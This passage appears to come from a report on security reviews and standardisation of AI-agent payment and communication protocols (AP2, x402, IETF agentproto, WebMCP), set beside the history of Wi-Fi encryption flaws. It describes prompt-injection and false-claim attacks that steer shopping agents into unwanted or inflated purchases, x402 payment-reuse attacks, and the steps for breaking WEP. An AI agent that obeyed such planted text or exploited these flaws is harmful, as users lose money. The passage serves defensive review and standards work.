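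Google's sample agent for users who are present leaves the limits blank, which weakens AP2's argument that limits bound the damage. Its sample agent for users who are away sets a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount, and the researchers checked which corrupted purchases from 27 models those limits would have caught. The payee list rejected all 634 purchases that sent the money to an attacker, and the maximum rejected all 534 with inflated prices. But 597 carts with an unwanted extra item passed, because the total hadn't changed. The researchers did not run a live test of the false-claim attack on the agent for absent users, such as the runner.

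Their proposed defence compares the cart with the products the shop displayed, which catches altered prices and added items. If the cart contains a more expensive product that the shop did display, the defence asks the user to confirm unless she has set a budget. It flagged all 68 steered purchases in their test. It also asked for confirmation in 16 honest cases where the more expensive product was the right choice and the user had given no budget. The runner would get no prompt, because the defence treats her $120 limit as permission to spend that much.

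The researchers reported the payment-method leak to Google's reward programme, which accepted it as a bug of moderate severity. When the researchers published, an engineer was working on a fix and Google was still reviewing their other findings.

### When the limits themselves are wrong

The false claim about the $85 shoes left the runner's limits unchanged. But a merchant can also influence those limits, because the shopping agent drafts them.

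*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) demonstrates this with a user who wants one camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will become clear at checkout. Part of the shopping agent is supposed to compare the draft mandate with the user's request, but a software update has made it more likely to accept explanations, and it approves the draft. The trusted surface accurately shows a maximum of $80 and no restriction on the payee. The user sees no warning, finds the explanation plausible and approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera.

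Their remedy is for the trusted surface to reject any maximum above the user's stated limit unless she explicitly agrees to it. This check seems worth requiring, since the surface runs ordinary code and can compare two numbers without judging whether what the merchant says is true.

The camera attack is one of 48 threats to version 0.2 that the researchers listed. They rated eight of these as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. Each rating averages a standard vulnerability score with a score for agent-specific risks, such as how independently the agent acts, and multiplies the result by 0.97. Planted text that distorts a mandate scored 7.2, or (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97, just above the "high" threshold of 7.0. The scores assume that a company has taken no precautions, so they are better for deciding what to fix first than for predicting losses.

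Another high-risk threat is that two agents fail to agree on using AP2 and continue without it. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping protocol that AP2 is designed to work with, mandates apply only if both the shop and the shopping platform support them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. This lets shops adopt AP2 gradually, but it may also let an attacker who can hide a shop's support for AP2 remove the protection.

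Outside criticism may already have improved the protocol. In February, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) described how an attacker could reuse version 0.1 mandates or apply them in the wrong context. Two months later, version 0.2 added defences against reuse, though Google may already have been working on them.

### The handover of April 2026

The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that Google was contributing AP2 and Mastercard was contributing Verifiable Intent. Mastercard had introduced Verifiable Intent the month before, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Developed with Google to work alongside AP2, it gives the companies in a payment a shared, signed record of what the user authorised. Louck and colleagues class it as proof after the event, which can help settle a dispute but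 doesn't prevent the purchase.

Two FIDO groups divide the work. The payments group, chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa, will review both contributions and develop them into specifications. A new authentication group will work on how a user delegates a task to an agent and how a website can recognise the agent as that user's. Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta.

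All parties wanted to move fast. In WIRED's *The Race Is on to Keep AI Agents From Running Wild*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, said the technology's speed "compresses standards timelines that in the past might have taken two or three years". Representatives of Google and FIDO made similar comments to WIRED.

Companies were already selling agent payment services before the groups had standardised them. In March, IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026) reported that Mastercard, Visa and Google had given agents the ability to make purchases. The payments group therefore has to consider existing products when it decides what to change.

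### From draft to certificate

A FIDO specification usually starts as a working draft, becomes a review draft and ends as a proposed standard. Some also go through an implementation draft, which companies can build to before the text is final. FIDO can choose to publish its drafts early. In October 2024 it published working drafts on moving passkeys (its replacement for passwords) between password managers, and asked for comments.

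The agent work has been less open so far. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* invites members to join both groups and suggests that others look into membership. Neither group appeared to have published a draft by early December 2026. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, said in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the question of how to confirm who is behind an agent's purchase was still unresolved.

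Google had developed AP2 in public, and its first roadmap invited feedback from anyone in commerce or payments. Researchers can still attack version 0.2, which remains available, but anyone who finds a flaw in it can't tell whether FIDO's members have already fixed it in their own draft. Outsiders also can't yet find any new flaws the members may have introduced in that draft.

Certification follows approval. Shikiar wrote at the launch that FIDO's certification programmes "ensure that implementations meet the specifications". For AP2, a tester might send a credential provider a $140 purchase under a $120 mandate and check that it refuses. This would catch careless implementations, which are probably common in a new protocol. But a product could pass every such test and its agent could still buy the poor $119 pair, since that price is within the $120 limit.

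FIDO could also test how well agents resist planted text. It already grades devices that hold passkeys by how well they withstand attack. Louck and colleagues have published 1,544 test scenarios, partly so that AP2's maintainers can run them before each release of the sample agents. But a certificate based on a fixed set of attacks could be misleading, since rewording alone nearly tripled the success rate of one of the researchers' attacks. FIDO would have to keep writing new attacks and retest an agent whenever its maker changed the model.

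### Mastercard and Visa in the chair

There are good reasons for card networks to lead the payments group. They see fraud across thousands of banks and shops, they know how disputes work, and banks are unlikely to adopt a specification that the networks oppose. They also bear losses when agent payments go wrong. Fourez told WIRED that Mastercard would stand behind cardholders, but that the cost is very high when criminals exploit a system. Mastercard therefore has a stronger motive for careful review than a software company that bears none of the loss.

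The networks also want agents to shop and pay by card. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, describes payment companies racing to shape AI shopping while consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money. Extra confirmation would protect some shoppers but interrupt sales. Neither chair of the payments group comes from a shop or a consumer organisation. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* describes a public discussion the group held with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which was not part of FIDO's approval process.

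Google is in a similar position. It wrote AP2, helped to write Verifiable Intent, and holds the posts of chair and vice-chair in the authentication group. Its engineers understand the design best, and they have the most to lose if a reviewer concludes that it needs to change.

The rule on buying two pairs of shoes would be a good test of the payments group's independence. Changing the rule's MAY to a MUST would require credential providers, card networks or processors to record which mandates agents have already used. Mastercard and Visa would have to do some of that work or persuade their partners to do it. If the final specification contains the stricter rule, the chairs' expertise will have influenced it more than any wish to avoid the extra work.

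The card networks are also working on agent payments outside FIDO. In September 2026, Visa and Mastercard joined Ant International, a payments company, in an effort to identify and verify shopping agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). A month later, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that EMVCo, a standards company owned by the card networks, was developing a way to share what a consumer had authorised an agent to do. That sounds close to the purpose of Verifiable Intent. FIDO has promised to coordinate with other standards groups, which will matter if EMVCo and FIDO end up with different rules for the same purchase.

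### Three rival protocols

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025, thirteen days after AP2 according to *Protocol Deep Dive*. The protocol connects an AI assistant directly to a shop's checkout. OpenAI launched a checkout using it in ChatGPT the same day, starting with American sellers on Etsy, so customers could spend real money before outsiders had time to study it.

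Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol followed in October. An agent signs its requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell it from an unwanted bot. The signature would identify the runner's agent but wouldn't show whether planted text had misled it. No outside review is known to have preceded either launch.

In May 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, released x402, a protocol that lets AI agents pay websites. The website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent signs a small payment in digital currency and repeats the request. A separate company, the facilitator, checks the payment and records it on a blockchain. Li, Wang and Wang (2026) published *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* a year later, and by then a public directory listed more than 13,000 services that accepted such payments. They knew of hardly any earlier formal analysis of the protocol.

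Most of their attacks exploit the fact that a website answers within milliseconds, but a blockchain payment can still fail after that. A seller that delivers at once may never receive the money, which happened in up to 5.18% of test payments even with an honest facilitator. If the seller doesn't record which payments it has already accepted, a buyer can reuse one. On a live service, a single payment bought 248 deliveries. An observer can also submit the buyer's payment before the facilitator does, so the buyer pays and gets nothing.

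Li and colleagues found 11 vulnerabilities in three software kits and four live services, and reported them privately to Coinbase. Some were bugs in one developer's code, such as a kit that delivered before payment. Others arose because the specification omitted details that developers needed to get right. The researchers recommend that sellers record each payment and the item it was for before they deliver. A reviewer could have proposed this precaution before launch. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a second security analysis of x402, appeared the same month.

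The researchers also got agents to choose one service in a simulated directory 71.8% of the time by writing an attractive description for it. No payment rule would fix this weakness.

AP2 had its first outside security analysis much sooner. *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* (Huang and Huang, 2025) was published on 6 October 2025, less than three weeks after Google's release. When Aviv and colleagues tested version 0.2 the following year, they had to build their own system because they could find no complete public deployment. Reviewers therefore had a chance to find faults in AP2 itself before many shoppers depended on it, but most of what they found was still unresolved when FIDO's members began their work in private.

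## The IETF, W3C and NIST: formal bodies after deployment

FIDO's members are working on agent payments in private, but anyone can read the IETF's mailing lists and meeting minutes. When IETF participants met in Vienna on 23 July 2026 to consider a working group on agent protocols, MCP was twenty months old and A2A was fifteen months old. The participants had to judge whether a formal body could still improve on protocols that companies were already using, and whether anyone would adopt the result.

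### The proposal

The proposed group, Agent Communication Protocols or "agentproto", grew out of a side meeting that Jonathan Rosenberg co-hosted at the IETF's Montreal meeting in November 2025, according to an IETF blog post. In March 2026 another session surveyed agent work at W3C, the Linux Foundation and 3GPP, which writes standards for mobile networks. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes that session as an attempt to coordinate, not to start a group. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) then requested a meeting to form one. The people who presented the proposal in Vienna worked for Cisco, Alibaba, Huawei, Nokia and China Mobile, and none worked for Anthropic or Google, which had written MCP and A2A.

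The main item was a protocol for long-lived sessions between agents, or between agents and tools. In the presenters' example, someone booking a business trip says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach every agent working on the hotel, possibly at several companies, without disturbing the ones working on the flight. The draft charter also included a "framework" document on how the session protocol would fit with other groups' work on identity, authorization and transport.

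The IETF calls this kind of meeting a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF. Participants consider whether the problem is clear, whether the IETF is the right place to work on it, whether the draft charter has the right scope, and whether enough people will do the work. They don't design a protocol there. The IETF's steering group then decides whether to approve a charter.

### The show of hands

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
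|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
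| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These figures come from the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). Participants favored forming a group by three to one but rejected its proposed scope by more than three to one. They could do both because a charter can change before approval. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, warned that "is it correct" doesn't mean "is it complete", so some of the 124 may have wanted to add to the scope and others to cut it.

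The last two rows are more worrying for the proposal, because more than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to implement the protocols. The organisers added the question about implementing during the session, and only 110 people answered it, so the true number of willing implementers may be higher. But an earlier IETF proposal on router authentication had lost its reviewers because the major vendors didn't plan to build it.

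None of the votes was binding, and the chairs still had to confirm the results on a mailing list. The minutes are a draft that Orie Steele, one of the chairs, compiled with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from the note-takers' text, the chat and the slides. Steele asked participants to correct them. The model is unlikely to have got the vote counts wrong, but it could have attributed a remark to the wrong person or made a vague one more definite, so the arguments below are less certain than the counts.

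### Whether to wait for a proof of concept

Stephen Farrell thought the authorization information that agents would have to pass along was very complicated, and saw no proof of concept showing that they could handle it safely. He suggested dropping the framework and waiting for others to show that it could be done, after which the group could decide which gaps to fill. He also doubted that the world would take notice of a group with a smaller scope.

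Cullen Jennings of Cisco had a similar doubt, saying that some uses might not be possible with reasonable security today, but he reached the opposite conclusion. He wanted protection well beyond current practice, and saw the IETF's rigour on security and privacy as a reason to do the work there.

The available evidence supports their shared doubt. In the simulated insurance claim described earlier, an agent could still gain extra authority in a system researchers had built to prevent such abuse. Farrell could fairly say that nobody should standardise such a mechanism yet.

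Waiting has a drawback too, because companies will keep passing tasks between agents in the meantime. The IETF could address both concerns by publishing requirements and a threat model first and leaving the protocol until somebody has a working design. The draft charter included use cases, a gap analysis and requirements, but it called for developing the framework in parallel with the protocol.

Others wanted to limit what agents pass on. Justin Richer argued that not every part of a system should know everything or hold all the rights. In the Lisbon booking, the payment agent needs the €600 limit but not the traveller's calendar. Ted Hardie added that a token showing which task a message belongs to should stay separate from a token that authorises an action. Otherwise, a hotel agent that only needs to label its messages "Lisbon trip" might also be able to spend money on that trip.

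Brian Trammell asked for the smallest set of basic functions that would support what is new about agents. In his view, agents are just programs talking to each other, and what is new is how readily their connections change. He wanted a small set so that the IETF could get something useful done, but a smaller protocol would also be easier to review.

### Why MCP and A2A users would move

Santosh Pallagatti pointed out that MCP and A2A already manage sessions and context at scale, and asked why their communities would rebuild them on a new IETF layer. Dan Druta wanted the charter to calm fears that companies would have to "rip and replace" what they had.

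MCP was moving in the other direction. Its July version, published five days after the meeting, removed sessions, so that any machine could answer any request. When a server stores the state of a conversation, the next request must reach the same machine or one that shares its memory. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the break with earlier versions matters most for services that run across many servers. Rosenberg's reply to this kind of objection was that a session protocol could work at that scale too, and that MCP's difficulties were evidence that one was needed. That may be true, but developers who had just removed session code from their servers would want to see such a protocol working before they added sessions again.

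A more modest idea is for the IETF to define what a context identifier means and for A2A to use that definition. Trammell suggested this after Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A already has such an identifier for agents working toward the same objective. The definition could improve security, because A2A's rules leave it unclear who owns a context, but only if A2A's steering committee adopted it.

Dapeng Liu of Alibaba reported that someone from MCP had proposed a change to the draft charter, which suggests some cooperation. Outside pressure probably matters less here than whether people from MCP and A2A help write the text.

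### Who is responsible for which part

The session's organisers sent most security questions to other groups. Under the rule in the IETF's slides, if another group's protocol needs changing, agentproto raises the issue and that group decides. For the hotel booking, the division would be roughly as follows.

| Question | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| How does the assistant find the hotel's agent? | DAWN, another proposed IETF group |
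| Which program is making this request? | WIMSE, an IETF group on the identity of running programs |
| What may that program do for the traveller? | The IETF's OAuth group |
| How do the agents keep, pause or cancel a shared task? | Agentproto |
| What do requests to tools and other agents contain? | MCP and A2A, at the Linux Foundation |
| Who is responsible for the agent after its credentials expire? | No group named |
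| Has planted text misled the assistant? | Out of scope for agentproto |

This division makes sense because OAuth specialists are better placed than video transport experts to review a token, and MCP's history shows the risk of a new project writing its own authorization rules. But gaps can remain between the groups' work even when each group does its own part well.

Flanagan gives an example involving two other IETF groups. AIPREF is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but it does not authenticate the programs that visit. Web Bot Auth is developing a way to do so. A publisher that uses both can state its wishes and identify visitors, but will still not know whether the visitors obeyed.

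Revoking permission is harder. Suppose the traveller withdraws her assistant's access halfway through the booking. OAuth lets the authorization server cancel the assistant's token, but by then the hotel's agent may have obtained its own token from the payment company, and cancelling the first doesn't necessarily cancel the second. An agentproto session might pass the cancellation to the other agents, unless one of them is offline. Pamela Dingle pointed out in Vienna that starting a session is easy but revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available. To be safe, the payment agent would have to check that the permission is still valid before taking the money. That rule could go in OAuth, in AP2 or in the session protocol, so each group could reasonably leave it to another.

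Naveed Ihsanullah asked about responsibility that outlasts a session. The draft charter gives revocation and auditing as reasons for an agent to have its own identity, but WIMSE and OAuth deal with credentials for a running program, and those credentials expire. If the hotel's agent overcharges the traveller and she notices three weeks later, she needs to know which company was responsible for that agent at the time. Ihsanullah asked whether the gap analysis would treat a lasting owner as a requirement or assume that another group was handling it, and if so, which one. The minutes record no answer. Thomas Hardjono asked a related question about legal liability and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested.

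The charter also excluded "AI agent behavioral security", which would presumably cover a hotel review that hijacks an assistant. It left room for measures that limit the damage, such as a standard way to ask the user for confirmation. Altanai Bisht objected to excluding the whole subject and argued that the protocol could at least carry signals that help applications detect misuse.

The framework was the obvious place to record gaps like these, but it was the least popular part of the plan. Farrell wanted to drop it, Arnaud Taddei opposed it, and Trammell would have kept it only for terminology. Eliot Lear recalled an earlier IETF framework that arguably nobody deployed, but he also thought that writing down an implicit framework could reveal what was missing. If the group drops the document, it should assign someone else to follow one task through every protocol and check that each group's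 assumptions match what the next group guarantees.

### Using the standards that already exist

While agentproto's supporters proposed a new protocol, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) argued that agents mostly need existing ones, properly combined. The draft, known by its file name draft-klrc-aiagent-auth, proposed applying or extending WIMSE and OAuth. Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho worked for Defakto Security, AWS and Zscaler. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about, sums up the argument: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap."

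The draft treats an agent as a workload, a running program like those companies already manage by the thousand. A company would give its booking agent an identity and credentials tied to a cryptographic key, and the agent would use OAuth to get permission for each service. Many programs instead use an API key, a fixed password that works for anyone who copies it. The draft's first version called such keys "an antipattern for agent identity", according to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*.

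SecureW2's headline wrongly attributes the draft to the IETF, which hadn't approved it. Anyone may submit an individual Internet-Draft. The IETF's standard notice, included for example in Campbell's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), states that such a draft is "not endorsed by the IETF" and has "no formal standing" in its standards process. Kasselman and his co-authors also intended their document to be informational, so even if the IETF published it in that form, it would be advice and not a standard.

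One advantage of the approach is that experts have already studied most of its parts. It makes stolen credentials less useful and helps a company identify which program made a request, but it doesn't help against prompt injection. Combining sound parts can produce new flaws, as MCP's mix-up problem showed, so the combination needs its own review.

*Workload Authorization Grant* shows how much an assembly can leave for later. Its authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The proposal would let an agent on a trusted platform obtain a token from another company's authorization server without an administrator first setting up that agent. It covers agents that act on their own behalf. The hotel booking requires access on behalf of a user, which is out of scope, though the proposal is meant to work alongside other standards for delegation.

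### From Vienna to San Francisco

The vote in Vienna didn't create a working group. Three weeks earlier, the IETF's page for agentproto had listed it as "not chartered yet", and the participants left the meeting with a scope to rewrite and a promise of a new mailing list. When the IETF next met, in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, agentproto appeared as related work on the agenda for a different session. The agenda doesn't give agentproto's status, so the listing is evidence that people still considered the effort relevant but doesn't show that it had a charter.

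That session, another BoF, was called AUDIT and covered tracing what agents do with delegated authority. It took up part of the question Ihsanullah had asked in July. The agenda set aside time for privacy, examples from consumers and companies, and the difference between logging and auditing, and it ruled out presentations of solutions. The work was at an earlier stage than the products whose actions it might help people trace.

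*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes liability as perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. But records that settle a dispute can also expose the user. Flanagan gives the example of an agent looking for a flight that suits its user's medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. No single company needs all of that information, but someone who can link the records might reconstruct it. Flanagan also points out that an agent can show it has authority without revealing who granted that authority. An audit standard could therefore have one party hold the user's identity and release it only in a dispute, though someone would have to decide who that party is and when it must release the name.

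The OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session in San Francisco on what a client identifier identifies. If an assistant starts a second agent to compare room prices, both may run the same software, but only one may need access to the calendar. An identifier for the software can't distinguish the two. Giving each running copy its own identifier could solve this, but it would give other companies more to track.

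The most concrete change concerned the Kasselman draft. Flanagan (2026) notes in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that by early December the draft's approach, now called AIMS, had a draft in the WIMSE group. The file name begins with "draft-ietf-wimse", the form the IETF uses once a working group has adopted a document. Adoption gives the group control of the text and commits it to working on the subject, but the group can still change any part of the text.

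Agentproto's organisers had planned to use whatever the authorization experts produced, but those experts hadn't yet settled on an approach or a single venue. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth group held a series of online meetings in September to examine whether its old assumptions still applied to agents. Two independent proposals were both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's had become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while the one by Rosenberg and Pat White would extend OAuth at the IETF.

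### W3C and WebMCP

W3C's agent work has mostly taken place in community groups, which anyone can join. One of them, the AI Agent Protocol Community Group, began in 2025 and works on how agents find, identify and cooperate with each other. Community groups can publish specifications, but these aren't W3C standards and don't have to go through the wide review that W3C requires before a Candidate Recommendation.

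WebMCP came from a different community group, on machine learning, and engineers from Google and Microsoft helped write it. It lets a web page offer functions directly to an agent in the user's browser. A hotel's page might offer a "search rooms" function, which the agent can call instead of working out which buttons to press. Google made an early version available in Chrome in February 2026 for developers who switched it on. The code therefore reached a browser before W3C's process required a formal security review, although an optional preview exposes far fewer people than a general release.

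The preview was a sensible time to look for problems, before thousands of sites depended on the design. A hotel's page could describe a function as holding a room when it actually charges the traveller's card. The agent would call that function in a browser where the traveller may already be logged in. The browser could require her to confirm any purchase, but only if it recognised that the function makes a purchase.

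### NIST's initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. That month, a NIST cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to agents and asked for comments. Later blog posts include *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second in a series on agent identity and authorization.

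None of this obliges companies to act. NIST isn't a regulator, and a concept paper or blog post isn't a standard. Some of NIST's formal standards, notably those on cryptography, are binding on federal agencies, and companies that sell to those agencies have to follow them too. An agency could give NIST's advice on agents similar force, at least for the products it buys, by writing it into a purchasing contract.

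## Wi-Fi: encryption broken after deployment, and objections overruled later

The formal standards bodies began work on agent protocols after companies had deployed them. The Wi-Fi standard was written before deployment, but its encryption was flawed. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published the standard, 802.11, in 1997. Manufacturers built its encryption into their hardware, and by 2001 researchers had shown how to read the traffic, alter it and recover the key. The IEEE finished a lasting replacement in 2004. The Wi-Fi industry later adopted a password protocol that reviewers had already criticised in public, and several of their warnings proved correct.

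### How WEP encrypted a message

The original encryption, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), depended on a secret key. The standard didn't specify how to distribute keys, so most networks used a single key for every device. Arbaugh, Shankar and Wan (2001) criticised the committee for leaving this and other difficult problems unsolved.

Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001), describe what happens when a laptop sends a packet, a small chunk of data:

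1. The laptop calculates a checksum, a short number meant to reveal transmission errors, and attaches it to the message.
2. It picks a 24-bit number for the packet.
3. A cipher called RC4 turns the secret key and the 24-bit number into a long string of random-looking bits, the keystream.
4. Wherever the keystream has a 1, the laptop flips the corresponding bit of the message and checksum. Wherever it has a 0, the laptop leaves the bit alone.
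5. The laptop sends the result, along with the 24-bit number in the clear.

The receiver has the secret key, so it can generate the same keystream and flip the bits back. The 24-bit number is meant to give each packet a different keystream even though the key stays the same.

If two packets use the same number, they also use the same keystream. Suppose the keystream is 1011 and the messages are 0110 and 0011. The encrypted versions are 1101 and 1000, which differ in the second and fourth bits, just as the messages do. An eavesdropper who knows one message can therefore work out the other without the key. The eavesdropper can often get a known message easily, by emailing somebody on the network and waiting for the email to be sent over the Wi-Fi.

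### Sixteen million numbers

A 24-bit number has 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible values. Borisov and colleagues considered a busy access point, the device that connects a wireless network to the internet, sending 1,500-byte packets at 5 megabits per second. At that rate, about 417 packets a second, the access point would use every value in about 11 hours and then have to repeat them.

Picking the numbers at random produces repeats much sooner. Among *n* packets there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching. The probability of no match is roughly e^(−*n*²/(2 × 2^24)), which falls to one half at about 4,800 packets. The busy access point would send that many in 12 seconds.

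Some products repeated initialization vectors more often than random selection would have. The cards that Borisov and colleagues examined reset the vector to zero each time someone inserted them into a laptop, then counted up, so low values recurred often. A better card could have delayed the repeats but not prevented them, because the standard fixed the vector's length at 24 bits.

The standard also recommended, but did not require, changing the number for every packet. A receiver therefore had to accept repeated numbers or risk rejecting packets from a product that followed the standard. An attacker who learned the keystream for one number could keep forging packets with that keystream. MCP's optional issuer name creates a similar weakness.

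### Why the checksum didn't stop tampering

WEP's checksum, CRC-32, is good at catching accidental errors. It is also linear: if ⊕ means flipping the bits of one string wherever another has a 1, and c(M) is the checksum of message M, then

c(M ⊕ D) = c(M) ⊕ c(D).

An attacker chooses a pattern D of bits to flip, then XORs D into the encrypted message and c(D) into the encrypted checksum. The receiver decrypts these to the message M ⊕ D and the checksum c(M) ⊕ c(D), which is the correct checksum for the altered message. The attacker needs neither the key nor the original message.

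An attacker could also tamper with a packet to read its contents. Borisov and colleagues described changing the packet's destination to a computer the attacker controls, so that the access point would decrypt the packet and forward it there over the internet. The attacker has to guess the original destination and correct a second checksum, but both are often feasible. A keyed authentication code, which nobody can calculate without the secret key, would have prevented this.

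WEP's login procedure was also flawed. The access point sent a random string unencrypted, and the device returned it encrypted. Anyone listening could derive the keystream from the two versions and use it to log in.

### From repeated numbers to the key itself

The first criticisms came in papers submitted to the 802.11 working group. Simon, Aboba and Moore described some weaknesses in March 2000, and Jesse Walker followed in October with "Unsafe at any key size". Manufacturers were selling a version of WEP with a longer key, but this left the 24-bit number unchanged. Borisov and colleagues credited both papers with anticipating their results on repeats, but believed their findings on the checksum were new. They read traffic using ordinary cards with altered settings, but thought that injecting forged packets would require further work on the cards' internal software.

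Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir (2001) then found a way to recover the secret key. RC4 scrambles its key into a starting arrangement before producing keystream, and they showed that this scrambling is imperfect. WEP formed the RC4 key by combining the public 24-bit number with the secret key, so an eavesdropper always knew part of it. For certain public numbers, the first byte of keystream gives a statistical hint about a byte of the secret key. Packets start predictably, so an eavesdropper can work out that first byte, collect hints from many packets and take the most common value. Fluhrer (2001) called WEP's use of RC4 "completely insecure" in a talk that October, *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4*.

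By then the attack had already worked in practice. In August 2001, Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin reported in *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP* that they had recovered a network's 128-bit key with its administrator's permission.

### WPA and 802.11i

The working group needed a secure design, but it also needed an interim repair for the cards people already owned. Those cards had RC4 built in and little spare computing power, so the repair had to keep RC4 and work as a software update. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group that certifies Wi-Fi products, introduced the repair in 2003 as Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA).

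WPA's encryption method, TKIP, lengthened the packet number to 48 bits, enough to last the busy access point more than 21,000 years. It derived a new RC4 key for each packet and rejected packets with old numbers. It also added a keyed check against tampering, but the check was weak because it had to be simple enough to run on old cards. To compensate, a network that detected two forgeries within a minute stopped for a minute, which let attackers take it offline.

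TKIP worked around RC4's weakness without removing it. *RC4 stream cipher variants and their use in IEEE P802.11 WLAN* (Struik, 2002) proposed changing the cipher to remove nearly all of the bias. The permanent standard, 802.11i, replaced RC4 with a newer cipher, AES, in 2004, four years after the first paper on WEP's weaknesses. Products certified to the standard carried the name WPA2. Many older cards couldn't run WPA2, so some owners had to buy new equipment.

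In 2005 researchers proved the correctness of WPA2's handshake, the exchange in which a device and an access point agree on keys. But attacks on it appeared in 2017, as Vanhoef and Ronen recount in *Dragonblood* (2019). An attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset its packet numbers, so the numbers repeated, as they had in WEP. The proof hadn't modelled when a device installs the key.

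### What went wrong with WEP's review

People often explain WEP's failure by saying that export rules weakened it, that outsiders couldn't see it, or that no cryptographer worked on it. Some of these explanations have better evidence than others.

Borisov and colleagues write that the standard used 40-bit keys because of American limits on exporting cryptography, and such keys were short enough to find by trying them all. But the attacks that used the repeats and the checksum worked just as well against longer keys, so the export limits don't explain the flaws that made WEP famous.

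The complaint about access is also partly right. Anyone could buy the standard, but it cost hundreds of dollars. Borisov and colleagues thank two people for helping them get it but don't say who could read the drafts. They argue that many of the flaws would almost surely have disappeared if cryptographers had examined WEP before its approval. This is convincing for the checksum, because researchers had published on the danger as early as 1985, and Steven Bellovin had described similar problems in IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic, in 1996. The argument is less convincing for the RC4 attack, which Fluhrer and colleagues published four years after the standard.

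The claim that no cryptographer took part goes beyond what the critics wrote. Borisov and colleagues say only that secure design takes expertise beyond network engineering, and they write that WEP's designers apparently knew the danger of repeated keystreams. The working group did examine RC4 in some detail. In a submission, Fischer (1995) estimated that setting up the cipher took about 1,280 memory operations. This is evidence of concern about speed, but we can't infer from it how many people in the group could judge the cipher's security.

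### Dragonfly and the time a password takes

Under WPA2, an eavesdropper who recorded one login to a home network could test millions of passwords without contacting the network again. Dan Harkins designed Dragonfly in 2008 to prevent this by requiring a new exchange with the network for every guess. The IEEE added a version to 802.11 in 2011, and the Wi-Fi Alliance made it part of its WPA3 certification in 2018.

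Dragonfly first turns the password into a point on an elliptic curve. The device hashes the password with a counter and both devices' hardware addresses, then tests whether the result gives a valid point. If it doesn't, which happens about half the time, the device raises the counter and tries again, so some passwords take longer than others.

If an attacker learns from the timing of a login that the first try failed, they can repeat that try on their own computer for every password in a list and cross out the half that would have succeeded. They then pretend to be a device with a different address, which changes the hash. The same password now gives a new result, so they can cross out half of the remaining list.

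Vanhoef and Ronen calculated that an attacker would need about 25 results on average to identify one password from a leaked list of 14 million. Searching a list of 10 billion would cost less than a dollar in rented computing power.

The main defence was to run at least 40 rounds every time, whatever the password. Only about one login in a trillion would need more. But 40 rounds are a lot of work for a small device, and an attacker can trigger them by sending fake logins. In one test, a cheap Raspberry Pi computer overloaded a professional access point with 70 fake logins a second, using the curve every WPA3 access point must support. The extra rounds also did not hide everything, since a malicious program on the same machine could observe how the calculation used memory.

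### Which objections predicted the flaws

Harkins had sought advice from the Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG), which advises IETF working groups on cryptography. Scott Fluhrer, who had helped break RC4 in WEP, broke the first version in February 2008, the month Harkins proposed it. Harkins changed the design and later thanked Fluhrer for the review.

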